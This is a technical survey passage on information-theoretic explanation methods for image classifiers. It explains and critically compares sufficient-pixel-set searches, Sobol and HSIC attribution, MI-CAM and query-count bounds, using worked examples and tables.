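D(S) = average of ½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))².

The rate-distortion function R(ε) is the size of the smallest set with a distortion of at most ε. For a yes-or-no classifier, the distortion is half the probability that the decision changes. In the example above, it is 0.1875 when nothing is kept, 0.125 when only x2 is kept, and 0 when only x1 is kept.

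For a classifier with continuous scores, the distortion has two parts:

D(S) = ½(Φ(x) − average of Φ(y))² + ½ × variance of Φ(y).

Suppose the score is 0.6 for the full image, and random fillings give 1.0 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The average is still 0.6, so marginalisation would show no change, but the variance makes the distortion 0.08.

The formula penalises increases in the score as well as decreases. If a picture shows a cat and a dog, and keeping only the cat raises the "cat" score from 0.6 to 0.95, the distortion is 0.06 even though the decision has become safer. A set with very low distortion may therefore have to include part of the dog. Rate-distortion explanations thus keep some of the evidence against the class, while searching for an information bottleneck tends to remove it.

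Trying every set is impossible, so Macdonald and colleagues give each pixel a value s between 0 and 1 and replace it with sx + (1 − s)n, where n is random noise. They then minimise

D(s) + λ × the sum of all s

by following derivatives. An information bottleneck mixes signal and noise in the same way but charges for bits instead of the sum of the mask.

The method estimates the distortion by tracking the mean and variance of the activations through the network, instead of sampling many noisy images. After each layer, it treats the activations as normally distributed. For example, if the input to a ReLU is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The method treats this output as normal too, although half of its values are exactly zero. This approximation makes the search practical, but the errors could build up in a deep network.

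The researchers tested the method on 50 images each from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and STL-10, a set of colour photographs. They started from random images, restored the original pixels in order of importance and measured the distortion. On MNIST, distortion fell fastest with their method, ahead of LIME, SmoothGrad and five others. On STL-10, their method had the lowest distortion when few pixels were visible, but not at every rate. This shows that the approximate search works, but the test favours their method because it measures the same quantity that the method minimises.

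### Why nobody can guarantee the smallest set

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete for every δ strictly between 0 and 1. Computer scientists consider such problems far too hard to solve for large inputs. An image of 784 black-or-white pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible sets of pixels, and checking even one of them exactly means counting how many fillings of the other pixels preserve the decision.

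Sampling largely removes the second difficulty. If one only needs to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall short of it by at least 0.1, then 220 random fillings give the right answer with probability at least two thirds, and more fillings raise that probability.

Finding a small set remains hard. For d inputs, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0, unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Keeping the entire image already comes within a factor of d, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better result in the worst case.

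The proof turns a logic puzzle into a classifier. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a given formula. Each variable becomes a group of inputs, all initially 1, and counts as true only if they all stay 1. Keeping a group fixed makes its variable true, while randomising it makes the variable almost certainly false. A group of ten, for example, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being all 1s. Choosing which groups to keep therefore amounts to choosing the variables' values. The classifier outputs 1 if these values satisfy the formula or if all the inputs in a separate, very large group are 1. A small set of inputs is therefore sufficient if the formula has a solution, but otherwise a sufficient set needs nearly all of the large group. An algorithm that could even roughly estimate the size of the smallest sufficient set would therefore solve the puzzle.

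Neural networks with a fixed number of layers can represent these classifiers, so the theorems apply to such networks too. But the theorems describe the worst case, and a network trained on photographs may be much easier to explain than one built from a logic puzzle. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, a 2025 paper on the same question, still describes the complexity of explaining different kinds of models as poorly understood. A user can check by sampling whether a set is sufficient, but "minimal" means only "the smallest set that the search found" unless the method proves that the set is minimal for that image.

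### Wavelets and shearlets

Searching for the fewest pixels tends to produce scattered dots. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by searching over wavelet coefficients instead. A wavelet transform describes an image as a sum of patterns of different sizes at different positions. For a row of four pixels with the values 6, 6, 2 and 2, a simple version records the average (4), half the difference between the averages of the left and right halves (2), and the differences within each half (0 and 0). The two nonzero numbers are enough to describe the whole row, including its sharp edge.

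CartoonX minimises distortion plus a penalty on the number of coefficients kept, then turns the masked coefficients back into a simplified image with smooth areas and clear edges. Measuring distortion by squared differences or by KL divergence made no significant difference to the explanations.

Whether a small sufficient set exists can depend on how the input is represented. Kolek and colleagues imagine a classifier that responds only to the direction of a point from the origin. Neither the horizontal nor the vertical coordinate alone is enough to preserve the output, but if the point is described by angle and distance, the angle is enough.

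CartoonX pictures have to be read differently from ordinary attribution maps. If only the average of the four pixels is kept, the row becomes 4, 4, 4, 4, which loses the edge but keeps the overall brightness. A blurred area in the picture therefore means that the classifier did not need the fine detail there, but the area may still matter.

Kolek and colleagues report lower distortion with fewer coefficients than competing methods. This comparison needs care because one coarse coefficient can affect a large part of the image, while a pixel affects only itself. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) also argues that cartoon-like explanations are easier to interpret, which concerns their plausibility, not their faithfulness.

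ShearletX, a later method by Kolek and others, uses shearlets, which are elongated, directional patterns that can describe curved edges more compactly. It comes with a measure of artefacts, which is the number of edges in the explanation that are absent from the original image, divided by the number of edges in the original. A mask with a hard border scores badly because the border adds an edge.

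### Causal minimal pixel sets

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) replace the random filling with a fixed one. They define an explanation as a set of pixels that is enough to get the original class when every other pixel has a preset masking value, and that has no smaller subset that is also enough. With a masking value of 0, the Boolean example has two explanations, x1 alone and x2 with x3. The second counts even though it is larger, because neither x2 nor x3 is enough alone. A pixel's "responsibility" is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation containing it, so x1 gets 1, and x2 and x3 get ½ each.

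They call the approach causal because it changes pixels and observes the result. It assumes that changing one pixel leaves the others unchanged, which is true of an image file even though neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Finding exact answers is again intractable in general, since even confirming that a given set is minimal is co-NP-complete.

Their tool, ReX, therefore uses an approximation. It cuts the image into four random rectangles, tests which combinations preserve the class, and keeps dividing the rectangles that matter until they contain fewer than ten pixels. It repeats this from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results into a responsibility map. It then adds pixels in descending order of responsibility until the classifier returns the original class. The final set is sufficient by construction, but it may contain redundant pixels.

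Chockler and colleagues applied the same final step to the maps of competing methods. These are the average sizes of the resulting sets on ImageNet photographs, as a share of the image:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 34.1% | 47.1% |

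ReX takes about six seconds per image and uses only the classifier's output. The paper reports that 3% to 5% of the image is generally enough for the decision. That is true of the two convolutional networks, but for the transformer the average ranges from 14% to 22% across four datasets. Grad-CAM may have done poorly on the transformer partly because it was designed for convolutional networks.

In another test, the researchers pasted black shapes into photographs without changing the predicted class. On ResNet50, 97% of the pixels in ReX's sets lay outside the shapes, compared with 85% to 92% for the other methods. This percentage is more informative than the size of a set, because a pasted shape should contribute little to the class and a very small set can be an artificial pattern that happens to trigger the class.

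### SEAMS

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, return to continuous masks. Their method, SEAMS, looks for a small mask that keeps a chosen output close to its original value. The output can be a class probability or an internal representation of the image. In a photograph of a sundae, a vision transformer gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for "ice cream" selected the white scoop, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" selected the brown sauce.

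SEAMS fills hidden pixels with a mixture of a heavily blurred copy of the image and a strongly distorted copy. The share of the distorted copy equals the mask's budget, which also limits how much of the image stays visible. For class probabilities, the budget usually ends up between 1% and 2%, so the filling is almost entirely the blurred copy. On ten images, the average class probability was 0.93 with a blurred filling and 0.68 with a grey one. For a picture of a coucal, a kind of cuckoo, it was 1.00 with blur and 0.26 with grey. Trędowicz and colleagues rightly say that the pixels are sufficient only together with the filling.

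They also kept the top 10% of pixels from each method's map and filled in the rest by interpolating between the visible ones. On the transformer ViT-B/16, SEAMS retained an average class probability of 74.2%, compared with 56.4% for the best competing method. On the smaller ViT-S/16, SEAMS retained 58.8%, but randomly scattered pixels still retained 51.6% because interpolation can reconstruct much of an image from evenly spread points. A high score on this test does not by itself show that a method found the important pixels.

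Repeated runs of SEAMS on one network gave similar masks, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Masks for ViT-S/16 correlated at only about 0.3 with masks for the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence, but the search may instead have found a different sufficient set for each. In another of their experiments, masks made for ConvNeXt-Tiny retained 60.3% on ViT-S/16, slightly more than the masks made for ViT-S/16 itself, so the same pixels evidently work for both networks.

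### Many different sets can be sufficient

If any three of ten equally good patches are enough for the decision, there are 120 smallest sets, and showing only one of them is an arbitrary choice. In a photograph of several starfish, Chockler and colleagues found four separate sets that were each enough for "starfish". When a photograph shows many objects of the same kind, SEAMS tends to highlight only one or a few of them.

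Wäldchen and colleagues reply that this is expected because images contain redundant information. They claim only that a good explanation should contain a sufficient set, not that such a set is a complete explanation. They also admit that a slight change in δ can lead to an entirely different set. Their reply is reasonable, but it means that the classifier may still use pixels outside the set, as with information bottlenecks.

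A method that is better at finding sufficient pixels can be worse at finding necessary ones, as Trędowicz and colleagues' results show. On ViT-B/16, the top 10% of pixels from SEAMS retained 74.2% of class probability, while those from LeGrad, a competing method, retained only 26.0%. But when the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels first, the probability averaged 23.2% over the test for LeGrad and 39.7% for SEAMS, so LeGrad was better at finding pixels whose loss hurts the prediction.

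One remedy is to report several sets. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a "complete reason" for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs, which combines all the sufficient reasons for a decision. In the Boolean example it is "x1, or x2 and x3". For photographs the full list would usually be far too long, but even a second set would show users that the first is not the only one.

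Adding pixels to a sufficient set can also make it insufficient. For example, x1 OR NOT x2 outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. If both inputs are random, the output is still 1 with probability 0.75, but fixing x2 at 1 lowers this to 0.5 because that value is evidence against an output of 1. Similarly, adding pixels from a dog can weaken a set that was sufficient for "cat". A user who enlarges a set as a precaution therefore has to test it again.

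### The answer depends on what replaces the other pixels

In the first Boolean example, the output stayed the same with probability 0.625 when no inputs were fixed. If each random input is 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, this probability rises to 0.981, and the empty set becomes sufficient even at δ = 0.95. The same problem arises with a fixed filling, because ReX's definition makes the empty set the explanation if a fully masked image already gets the original class.

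One response is to use a realistic distribution. In 2019, Khosravi and colleagues proposed "sufficient explanations", which Wäldchen and colleagues describe as the smallest sets for which the average prediction, over inputs from a chosen distribution, stays on the same side of the decision threshold. In 2021, another team that included Khosravi introduced probabilistic sufficient explanations, which also use a model of the data distribution. However, the average can stay on the same side of the threshold even when most fillings reverse the decision. For example, if 40% of fillings score 1.0 and 60% score 0.45, the average is 0.67, which is above a threshold of 0.5.

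Wäldchen and colleagues defend simple, unrealistic fillings with the example of a faulty boat classifier that recognises water instead of boats. A data model trained only on images of boats on water will fill in water around any visible boat. The boat then appears sufficient for the decision, and the fault stays hidden. Random content that ignores this correlation would show that the decision depends on the water. Kolek and colleagues avoid inpainting networks for a similar reason, since pixels that are easy to guess can then look unimportant.

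This argument is convincing for anyone looking for faults in a classifier. But a set that fails with random noise may fail only because the filled image is out-of-distribution. A realistic filling is better for testing how reliable a partial view would be on ordinary images. Trying several fillings on the same set helps to separate this question from the search for faults. If the boat is sufficient with realistic backgrounds but not on a road or in a field, the classifier probably depends on the water.

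## Measuring dependence between random masks and the classifier's output

A search for a sufficient set finds one selection of pixels, although many others might have worked. Random masks can also score every region at once, as in RISE and LIME. These methods run the classifier on hundreds or thousands of masked copies of the image and record which regions were visible and what the output was. If a region's visibility and the output are statistically dependent, the region matters to the classifier.

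RISE only averages the outputs and LIME fits a weighted sum, so both can miss a region whose effect depends on what else is visible. Suppose an image has two regions, A and B, each visible half the time. If A is visible, the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.5. If A is hidden, the classifier gives 1 when B is visible and 0 when B is hidden. Hiding A always changes the output by 0.5, yet the average output is 0.5 whether A is visible or not. RISE would therefore give A the same score as a region with no influence.

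### Sobol attribution

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, measure how much of the output's variance each region accounts for. Engineers and physicists have long used these shares, called Sobol indices, to find out which inputs drive a complicated model. Each region has two of them:

first-order index = variance of the average output for each mask value of the region / total variance

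total index = average variance of the output when only this region's mask value changes / total variance.

The first-order index measures the region's effect by itself, and the total index adds its effects in combination with other regions. In the example, the four equally likely outputs are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.125. Region A's first-order index is zero because the average output is the same for both states of A. If B stays fixed and only A changes, the output moves between 0.5 and 1 or between 0.5 and 0. The variance is 0.0625 either way, which is half of 0.125, so A's total index is 0.5.

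To estimate the total index, Fel and colleagues draw two sets of N random masks on an 11 by 11 grid. A mask value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so it can darken a cell partly instead of hiding it. For each region i they make a third set, which copies the first set except that region i takes its values from the second. If f(Aⱼ) is the output for mask j in the first set and f(Cⱼ) the output for its altered copy, then

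total index ≈ Σ (f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⱼ))² / (2N × total variance).

The 2 is there because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice the variance. The method needs N × (d + 2) classifier calls for d regions. With N = 32 and d = 121, that is 3,936 calls, about half as many as RISE uses.

On ResNet50V2, the total index had an average deletion score of 0.121, compared with 0.127 for RISE and 0.170 for the first-order index (lower is better). Fel and colleagues take the difference between the two indices as evidence that interactions between regions matter. They probably do, but the two estimates also differ in precision. If a region has no influence, f(Aⱼ) and f(Cⱼ) are identical and its estimated total index is exactly zero. The first-order estimate compares masks that share only one region, and with 32 such pairs its random error would be around 0.25 for normally distributed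 outputs. First-order indices add up to at most 1, so across 121 regions they average less than 0.01, and a first-order map at these settings would be mostly noise.

Variance has no sign, so a region that counts against the class scores as highly as one that supports it. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a variant that hides each region once and makes its score negative if the class becomes more probable. The variant had a worse deletion score on ResNet50V2, at 0.145.

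### HSIC attribution

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which detects changes in the whole distribution of outputs. HSIC compares runs in pairs. If a region matters, two runs should tend to have more similar outputs when the region was visible in both or hidden in both than when it was visible in only one.

For p runs, the method fills one p by p table, K, with the similarities between the region's mask values, and another, L, with the similarities between outputs. The estimate is

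HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / (p − 1)²,

where H is a matrix that subtracts the row and column averages, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Novello and colleagues use masks that hide each cell completely with probability one half. In that case the quantity being estimated reduces to

A region's HSIC is one quarter of the amount by which the average output similarity for pairs of runs with the region in the same state exceeds the average for pairs with it in different states.

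The similarity of two outputs y and y′ is exp(−(y − y′)²/2σ²), where σ is the median output, 0.5 in the example. The average similarity is 0.784 for pairs of runs with A in the same state and 0.607 for pairs with A in different states, so A's HSIC is 0.044.

Like mutual information, HSIC measures how far the joint distribution of visibility and output is from what it would be if the two were independent. Both are zero only under independence, though HSIC needs suitable similarity functions for this. HSIC also depends on how far apart the outputs are, which mutual information does not, and its values are not in bits. The table adds a second example, in which the classifier outputs 1 if both regions are visible or both are hidden, and 0 otherwise.

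| Region | Difference in average output | First-order Sobol | Total Sobol | HSIC | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.044 | 1 |
| B, first example | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.054 | 0.5 |
| Either region, second example | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information ranks A above B because one can always tell from the output whether A was visible. Sobol and HSIC rank B higher because B changes the output more. Novello and colleagues write that HSIC captures more diverse information than variance-based indices. This is true of the first-order Sobol index, but in the second example the total index detects both regions and HSIC detects neither.

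HSIC can recover such cases by scoring pairs of regions. With the similarity function that Novello and colleagues chose, subtracting the two regions' separate scores from their joint score leaves only the effect of their interaction, which is 0.108 in the second example. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, more than the highest-scoring single region, around the eye and forehead, at 8.2. Novello and colleagues picked such images by hand, since many images show no significant interactions. A 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of regions, so a few will look strongly linked by chance, and a user should check that the same pairs score highest with new masks.

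The method needs 764 calls in its fast version and 1,536 in its accurate one, because it uses the same calls to score every region, whereas Sobol attribution needs extra calls for each region. But part of the reduction comes from the coarser grid. On a 7 by 7 grid with N = 32, Sobol attribution would need 1,632 calls. Novello and colleagues also compared the methods on equal grids, and HSIC's ranking of regions stabilized with fewer calls than Sobol's or RISE's.

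Their results for ResNet50, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 764 calls | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 |
| HSIC, 1,536 calls | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.67 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.25 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 |

Novello and colleagues suggest that RISE scores better on insertion because its maps are more spread out, and that deletion favours sharp maps like those HSIC produces. If so, HSIC's lead on deletion may be partly due to the shape of its maps. Its speed advantage is better supported than its lead on deletion.

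With either method, around half of the image is missing or darkened in a typical run, so the scores describe how the classifier reacts to out-of-distribution inputs. The amount hidden can matter a lot, as Fel and colleagues found in an experiment on film reviews. Deleting words in the order given by Sobol attribution gave a language model an average score of 0.662, compared with 0.531 for the order found by removing one word at a time (lower is better). When they changed the masks to hide far fewer words, Sobol attribution reached 0.527.

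### MI-CAM

*MI CAM* (Iyer, Iyer and Ammal, 2025) uses mutual information without masks. Like Grad-CAM, the method takes a weighted sum of the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Each map's weight is its mutual information with a greyscale copy of the image. To calculate the weight, the method enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and pairs the activation at each position with the brightness at the same position. It calculates the joint distribution from these pairs, which number about 50,000 for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

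This calculation does not use the class, and Iyer and colleagues describe the method as class-agnostic. A photograph of a cat and a dog gets the same map for "cat" as for "dog". The calculation also leaves out the layers after the last convolutional one, so swapping the output labels of two classes would not change the map. The map shows which parts of the picture the feature maps depend on, but not why the classifier chose a class.

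The weights also favour features that cover large areas. If a feature is active over exactly the bright half of an image with two brightness levels, its mutual information with brightness is 1 bit. If it is active only on an object that fills a sixteenth of the image, the mutual information cannot exceed 0.34 bits, even though that object may decide the class. It is zero if the object has the same mix of brightness as its surroundings. *Informative Class Activation Maps* (2021) comes much closer to explaining the output. It starts from the mutual information between image regions and the label, and scores a region by how much more it contributes to one class than to another.

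Iyer and colleagues say that their maps are causal because the weights change considerably when they alter the image. But almost any quantity calculated from an image would change too. To demonstrate that a highlighted feature has a causal role, they would have to show that changing it changes the output. Iyer and colleagues also randomised the network's convolutional layers and found that the map dispersed, which shows that it depends on those layers.

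In the MI-CAM paper's tests on the VGG-16 network, the deletion score was 0.334 for MI-CAM and 0.364 for Grad-CAM. Keeping only the pixels with a map value above 0.5 reduced the class probability by an average of 79% for MI-CAM and 90% for Grad-CAM, so even MI-CAM's map lost most of the evidence. The paper also reports the highest insertion score for MI-CAM, 0.013 against 0.010. But according to the paper, the insertion test restores the least important pixels first. A good ranking should then raise the probability late and give a small area under the probability curve, so MI-CAM's score would be the worst.

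### The Metropolis-Hastings Explainer

Methods that reward a high class probability tend to hide whatever counts against the class. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* (CVPR 2026) instead introduces the Metropolis-Hastings Explainer, which looks for masks that keep the output close to its original value. In a picture of a cat and a dog, it rejects a mask that hides the dog if this makes "cat" much more probable. Rate-distortion explanations also penalise such increases, but they search for a single mask, while this method collects many.

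It starts from a random mask on an 8 by 8 grid and repeatedly proposes a changed version. If e is the distance between the outputs for the masked and the full image, the method accepts the new mask with probability

min(1, exp(−e_new) × Q(new→old) / [exp(−e_old) × Q(old→new)]),

where Q is the probability of proposing one mask from the other. It also requires e_new to be below a threshold, normally 0.1. Between two masks that both meet the threshold, the exponential terms differ by at most 10%, so the threshold does most of the selecting. Among otherwise equal masks, the method prefers those that show less of the image. After 4,000 proposals, it adds up the accepted masks, each weighted by its class probability.

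In tests on bird photographs, the class probability for the image seen through the map differed from the original by 0.12 to 0.14 on average for four of the five networks, compared with 0.19 to 0.24 for RISE. MHE-pro, a version of the method that works through several grid sizes, reduced the difference to between 0.10 and 0.11. The method therefore does what it was designed to do. However, it did worse than RISE on the usual deletion test (0.107 against 0.085) and insertion test (0.700 against 0.755) for ResNet50 on ImageNet. It also took 62 seconds per image, compared with 4 for RISE, mainly because each proposal depends on the previous mask and the runs are hard to do in parallel.

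The evidence that the Metropolis-Hastings Explainer (MHE) finds regions that count against the class is weak. The paper's supplement treats map values from 0.1 to 0.5 as negative regions and measures how hiding them changes the class probability, which should rise. On ImageNet, it instead fell by 0.18 to 0.53 across all five networks for MHE, and by 0.08 to 0.22 for MHE-pro. On average, then, the supposedly negative regions supported the class. The supplement concedes that this division may not suit the method, because some negative regions score as high as positive ones. If so, a user cannot tell negative regions from positive ones by looking at the map.

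A mask can also preserve the probability without preserving the reasons for it. If it hides one of the cat's ears and part of the dog, the two effects can cancel out, and the method will then accept the mask even though both regions influenced the original output.

### How many queries an explanation needs

All methods based on random masks are limited to the information in the classifier's outputs. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) treat explanation under this limit as a communication problem in *The Query Channel*. The explanation is a message, each run of the classifier on a masked image is a query, and the outputs are a noisy transmission from which the explanation method must recover the message.

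If the message is which k of d regions matter, and all choices are equally likely, it contains

log₂(number of ways to choose k regions out of d) bits.

Let C be the largest number of bits that a single query can convey about the explanation, so that T queries convey at most T × C bits. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if the explanation requires more than C bits per query, the probability of getting it wrong is at least 1 − exp(−AT) for some positive constant A. This probability approaches 1 as the number of bits required and the number of queries grow together. The result holds for every way of choosing the masks and analysing the outputs. They also show that if the explanation requires fewer than C bits per query, a method that tries every possible set of regions will eventually find the right one, provided the output is a weighted sum of the visible regions plus normally distributed noise.

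The following figures assume that each query conveys 0.05 bits:

| Regions to identify | Bits needed | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 44 | 880 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 78 | 1,560 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 464 | 9,300 |

If the number of important regions stays at ten, a grid with ten times as many cells requires less than twice as many queries. But an object that fills ten cells of the coarse grid fills about a hundred cells of the finer one, and marking it takes more than ten times as many queries. The theorem counts only exact answers as correct, so a method that finds 99 of the 100 regions fails. It also assumes that all sets of regions are equally likely. The cells of an object usually lie next to each other, so fewer bits are needed to identify them.

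For each query to convey only the assumed 0.05 bits, the noise in the noise model would need about fourteen times the variance of the signal. If the variances were equal, each query would convey half a bit, as in the diffusion example, and the first task would need only 88 queries.

An ordinary classifier has no such noise, since it returns the same output for the same masked image. Karakaya and Ercetin count the difference between the classifier and a weighted sum as noise, and note that treating it as normally distributed gives a lower bound on how much information a query can convey. But proving that an explanation is impossible requires an upper bound. Without noise, the only certain upper bound comes from the precision of the output. A 32-bit number can convey at most 32 bits, which shows only that 44 bits require at least two queries. The theorem is correct for noisy queries, but it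 does not establish a practical minimum number of queries for a real classifier.

The paper's experiments show that common methods need more queries than the theory requires. When two of 12 regions mattered, trying every pair succeeded at close to the predicted number of queries, while the regressions used in LIME and a related method, KernelSHAP, needed more. In another experiment, Karakaya and Ercetin removed the noise and added interactions between regions, and both linear methods they tested kept making errors. They interpret this as a shortage of information, but a weighted sum cannot represent interactions, no matter how many queries are used. A method that models pairs of regions might have succeeded with the same data.

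The image experiment uses one photograph of an astronaut and no trained classifier. Karakaya and Ercetin marked a rectangle around the face and wrote a function that returns the total brightness inside it plus random noise. They divided the picture into varying numbers of superpixels, made 300 queries each time, and used regression to estimate which superpixels mattered. The estimates correlated strongly with the correct answer for well under 150 superpixels, but the correlation dropped sharply as the number of superpixels approached 300.

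This result fits the theory, but it also has a simpler explanation. Once there are more superpixels than queries, the regression has more unknowns than equations, so it cannot determine them all even without noise. The experiment shows where this regression fails, but not that every other method would fail there too. The artificial function was also built to match the noise model, so its agreement with the theory is weak evidence about trained networks. The proof does not depend on the photograph, but testing whether the limit describes real image classifiers would require replacing the artificial function with a trained network. Adding more photographs without doing so would not help.

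## How these methods differ from gradient-based and perturbation-based attribution

Suppose a photograph contains two dogs, one in patch A and one in patch B. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 if at least one of the patches is visible, and 0.01 if both are missing. In a second photograph, patch A contains a dog's head and patch B its body. Here the probability is 0.99 only if both patches are visible, and 0.01 otherwise. The methods give the two patches these scores:

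| Method | Either patch is enough | Both patches are necessary | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 0.98 and 0.98 | Effect of a very small change to the patch |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 0.98 and 0.98 | Drop in probability from hiding this patch alone |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0 and 0 bits | 6.6 and 6.6 bits | Evidence the patch adds to the rest of the image |
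| Information bottleneck | High for one, near zero for the other | High for both | How precisely later layers need to receive the patch |
| Smallest sufficient set | One of the two | Both | Whether the patch belongs to a set that is enough for the decision |
| Shapley value | 0.49 and 0.49 | 0.49 and 0.49 | Average contribution over all orders of adding patches |
| Integrated gradients | 0.49 and 0.49 | 0.49 and 0.49 | Accumulated effect between the baseline and the image |

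The gradient rows in the table require an assumption about partly visible patches. If a and b are the visible fractions of patches A and B, the table uses a probability of 0.01 + 0.98(a + b − ab) for the first photograph and 0.01 + 0.98ab for the second. For the first photograph, the derivative with respect to a is 0.98(1 − b), which is zero when B is fully visible. This derivative averages 0.49 between a baseline with both patches hidden and the full image.

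The zeros in the first column are correct, since removing either dog alone changes nothing. But a user could easily conclude that neither dog matters, although removing both lowers the log-probability of the class by log₂(0.99/0.01) = 6.6 bits. Shapley values and integrated gradients avoid this mistake, but they give the same scores in both photographs, so they don't show whether either dog alone is enough for the classification. Occlusion and pointwise mutual information do show this, so the two kinds of score are more useful together.

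The bottleneck's entry in the first column applies if the classifier needs one clear dog. If two noisy dogs work equally well, the search may split the information between them, because weak signals add disproportionately few bits. By the formula given earlier, one average activation adds 0.46 bits at λ = 0.5, while two at λ = 0.25 add 0.20 bits together.

### Where the categories overlap

Many information-theoretic methods are also perturbation methods, and Yi and colleagues describe their own as one.

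If removed patches are filled in the same way, using pointwise mutual information instead of occlusion's subtraction has little effect on how patches are ranked. For a given image and class, the difference in probability, the difference in log-odds and the pointwise mutual information all grow as the probability without the patch falls, so all three rank individual patches in the same order. Averaging over overlapping patches can change the order slightly. Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the ranking, so if pointwise mutual information beats occlusion on these tests, the improvement comes almost entirely from the filling.

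Information bottlenecks belong to both of the older categories, since they disturb the network and use derivatives to decide where.

For a user, practical differences often matter more than the methods' category. The next table lists what some representative methods need at the settings described in earlier sections.

| Method | Access to the network | Cost per image | Baseline, filling or extra model |
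|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Derivatives | One forward and one backward pass | None |
| Integrated gradients | Derivatives | 20 to 300 derivative calculations | Baseline image |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and derivatives | One forward and part of a backward pass | None |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | One run per position | Grey filling |
| RISE | Outputs only | 4,000 to 8,000 runs | Black filling |
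| Pointwise mutual information | Outputs only | About 377,000 runs | Trained patch sampler |
| Information bottleneck | Activations and derivatives | About 100 runs | Mean and variance of each activation |
| L2X | Outputs only | One run of the selector, after training | Trained selector and predictor |
| ReX | Outputs only | About six seconds | Fixed masking value |
| HSIC attribution | Outputs only | 764 to 1,536 runs | Filling for hidden cells |

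The maps themselves also differ:

| Method | Unit | Resolution | Evidence against the class | Varies between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Change in score per change in pixel value | Pixels | Not distinguished | No |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the output | Pixels | Negative scores | No |
| Grad-CAM | None | 14 by 14 cells | Left out | No |
| Occlusion | Change in probability | Size of the square | Negative scores | No |
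| RISE | Average probability | 7 by 7 cells, smoothed | Below-average scores | Yes |
| Pointwise mutual information | Bits about the class | 8-pixel patches | Negative scores | Slightly |
| Information bottleneck | Bits about the features | 28 by 28 positions in ResNet-50 | Suppressed | Slightly |
| L2X | Selected or not | 4-pixel patches | Not shown | Only after retraining |
| ReX | In the set or not | Close to single pixels | Not shown | Yes |
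| HSIC attribution | Strength of dependence | 7 by 7 cells | Not distinguished | Yes |

Information bottlenecks and integrated gradients both require more access to a classifier than sending it images and reading the outputs. A user with full access has to decide whether attributions measured in bits are worth the extra computation. A bottleneck takes about a hundred times as long as Grad-CAM, and pointwise mutual information takes several thousand times as long as a bottleneck.

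### Tests by the methods' own developers

Schulz and colleagues compared their bottleneck with other methods using three measures. The first, Sensitivity-n, comes from earlier work by Ancona and colleagues. For many random sets of n pixels, it records how much the class score drops when the set is hidden, then calculates the correlation between that drop and the set's total attribution. A high correlation means that the total attribution of a set of pixels predicts the effect of hiding them. No map can achieve a perfect correlation for the photograph of two dogs, because hiding both dogs lowers the score by much more than the sum of the drops from hiding each one alone.

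When Schulz and colleagues hid scattered single pixels, the correlations were all below 0.1 and differed little between methods. They therefore hid 8 by 8 pixel tiles, which raised the correlations to about 0.3. The bottleneck did best once the tiles covered more than about 2,000 pixels. With very few tiles hidden, occlusion with an 8-pixel square correlated perfectly, only because its scores are defined as the drops in the classifier's score from hiding such tiles.

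The second measure, the degradation score, replaces the tiles of an image with a constant value, once from the most to the least important and once in the reverse order. It rescales the class probability p at each step to

(p − b)/(t − b),

where t is the average top probability for the original images and b is the average output for the fully degraded ones. The score is the area between the two curves. For example, suppose an image has four tiles. Removing the most important first gives 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0, and removing the least important first gives 1, 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0. The areas under the curves are 0.225 and 0.775, so the degradation score is 0.55. A random ranking scores zero on average.

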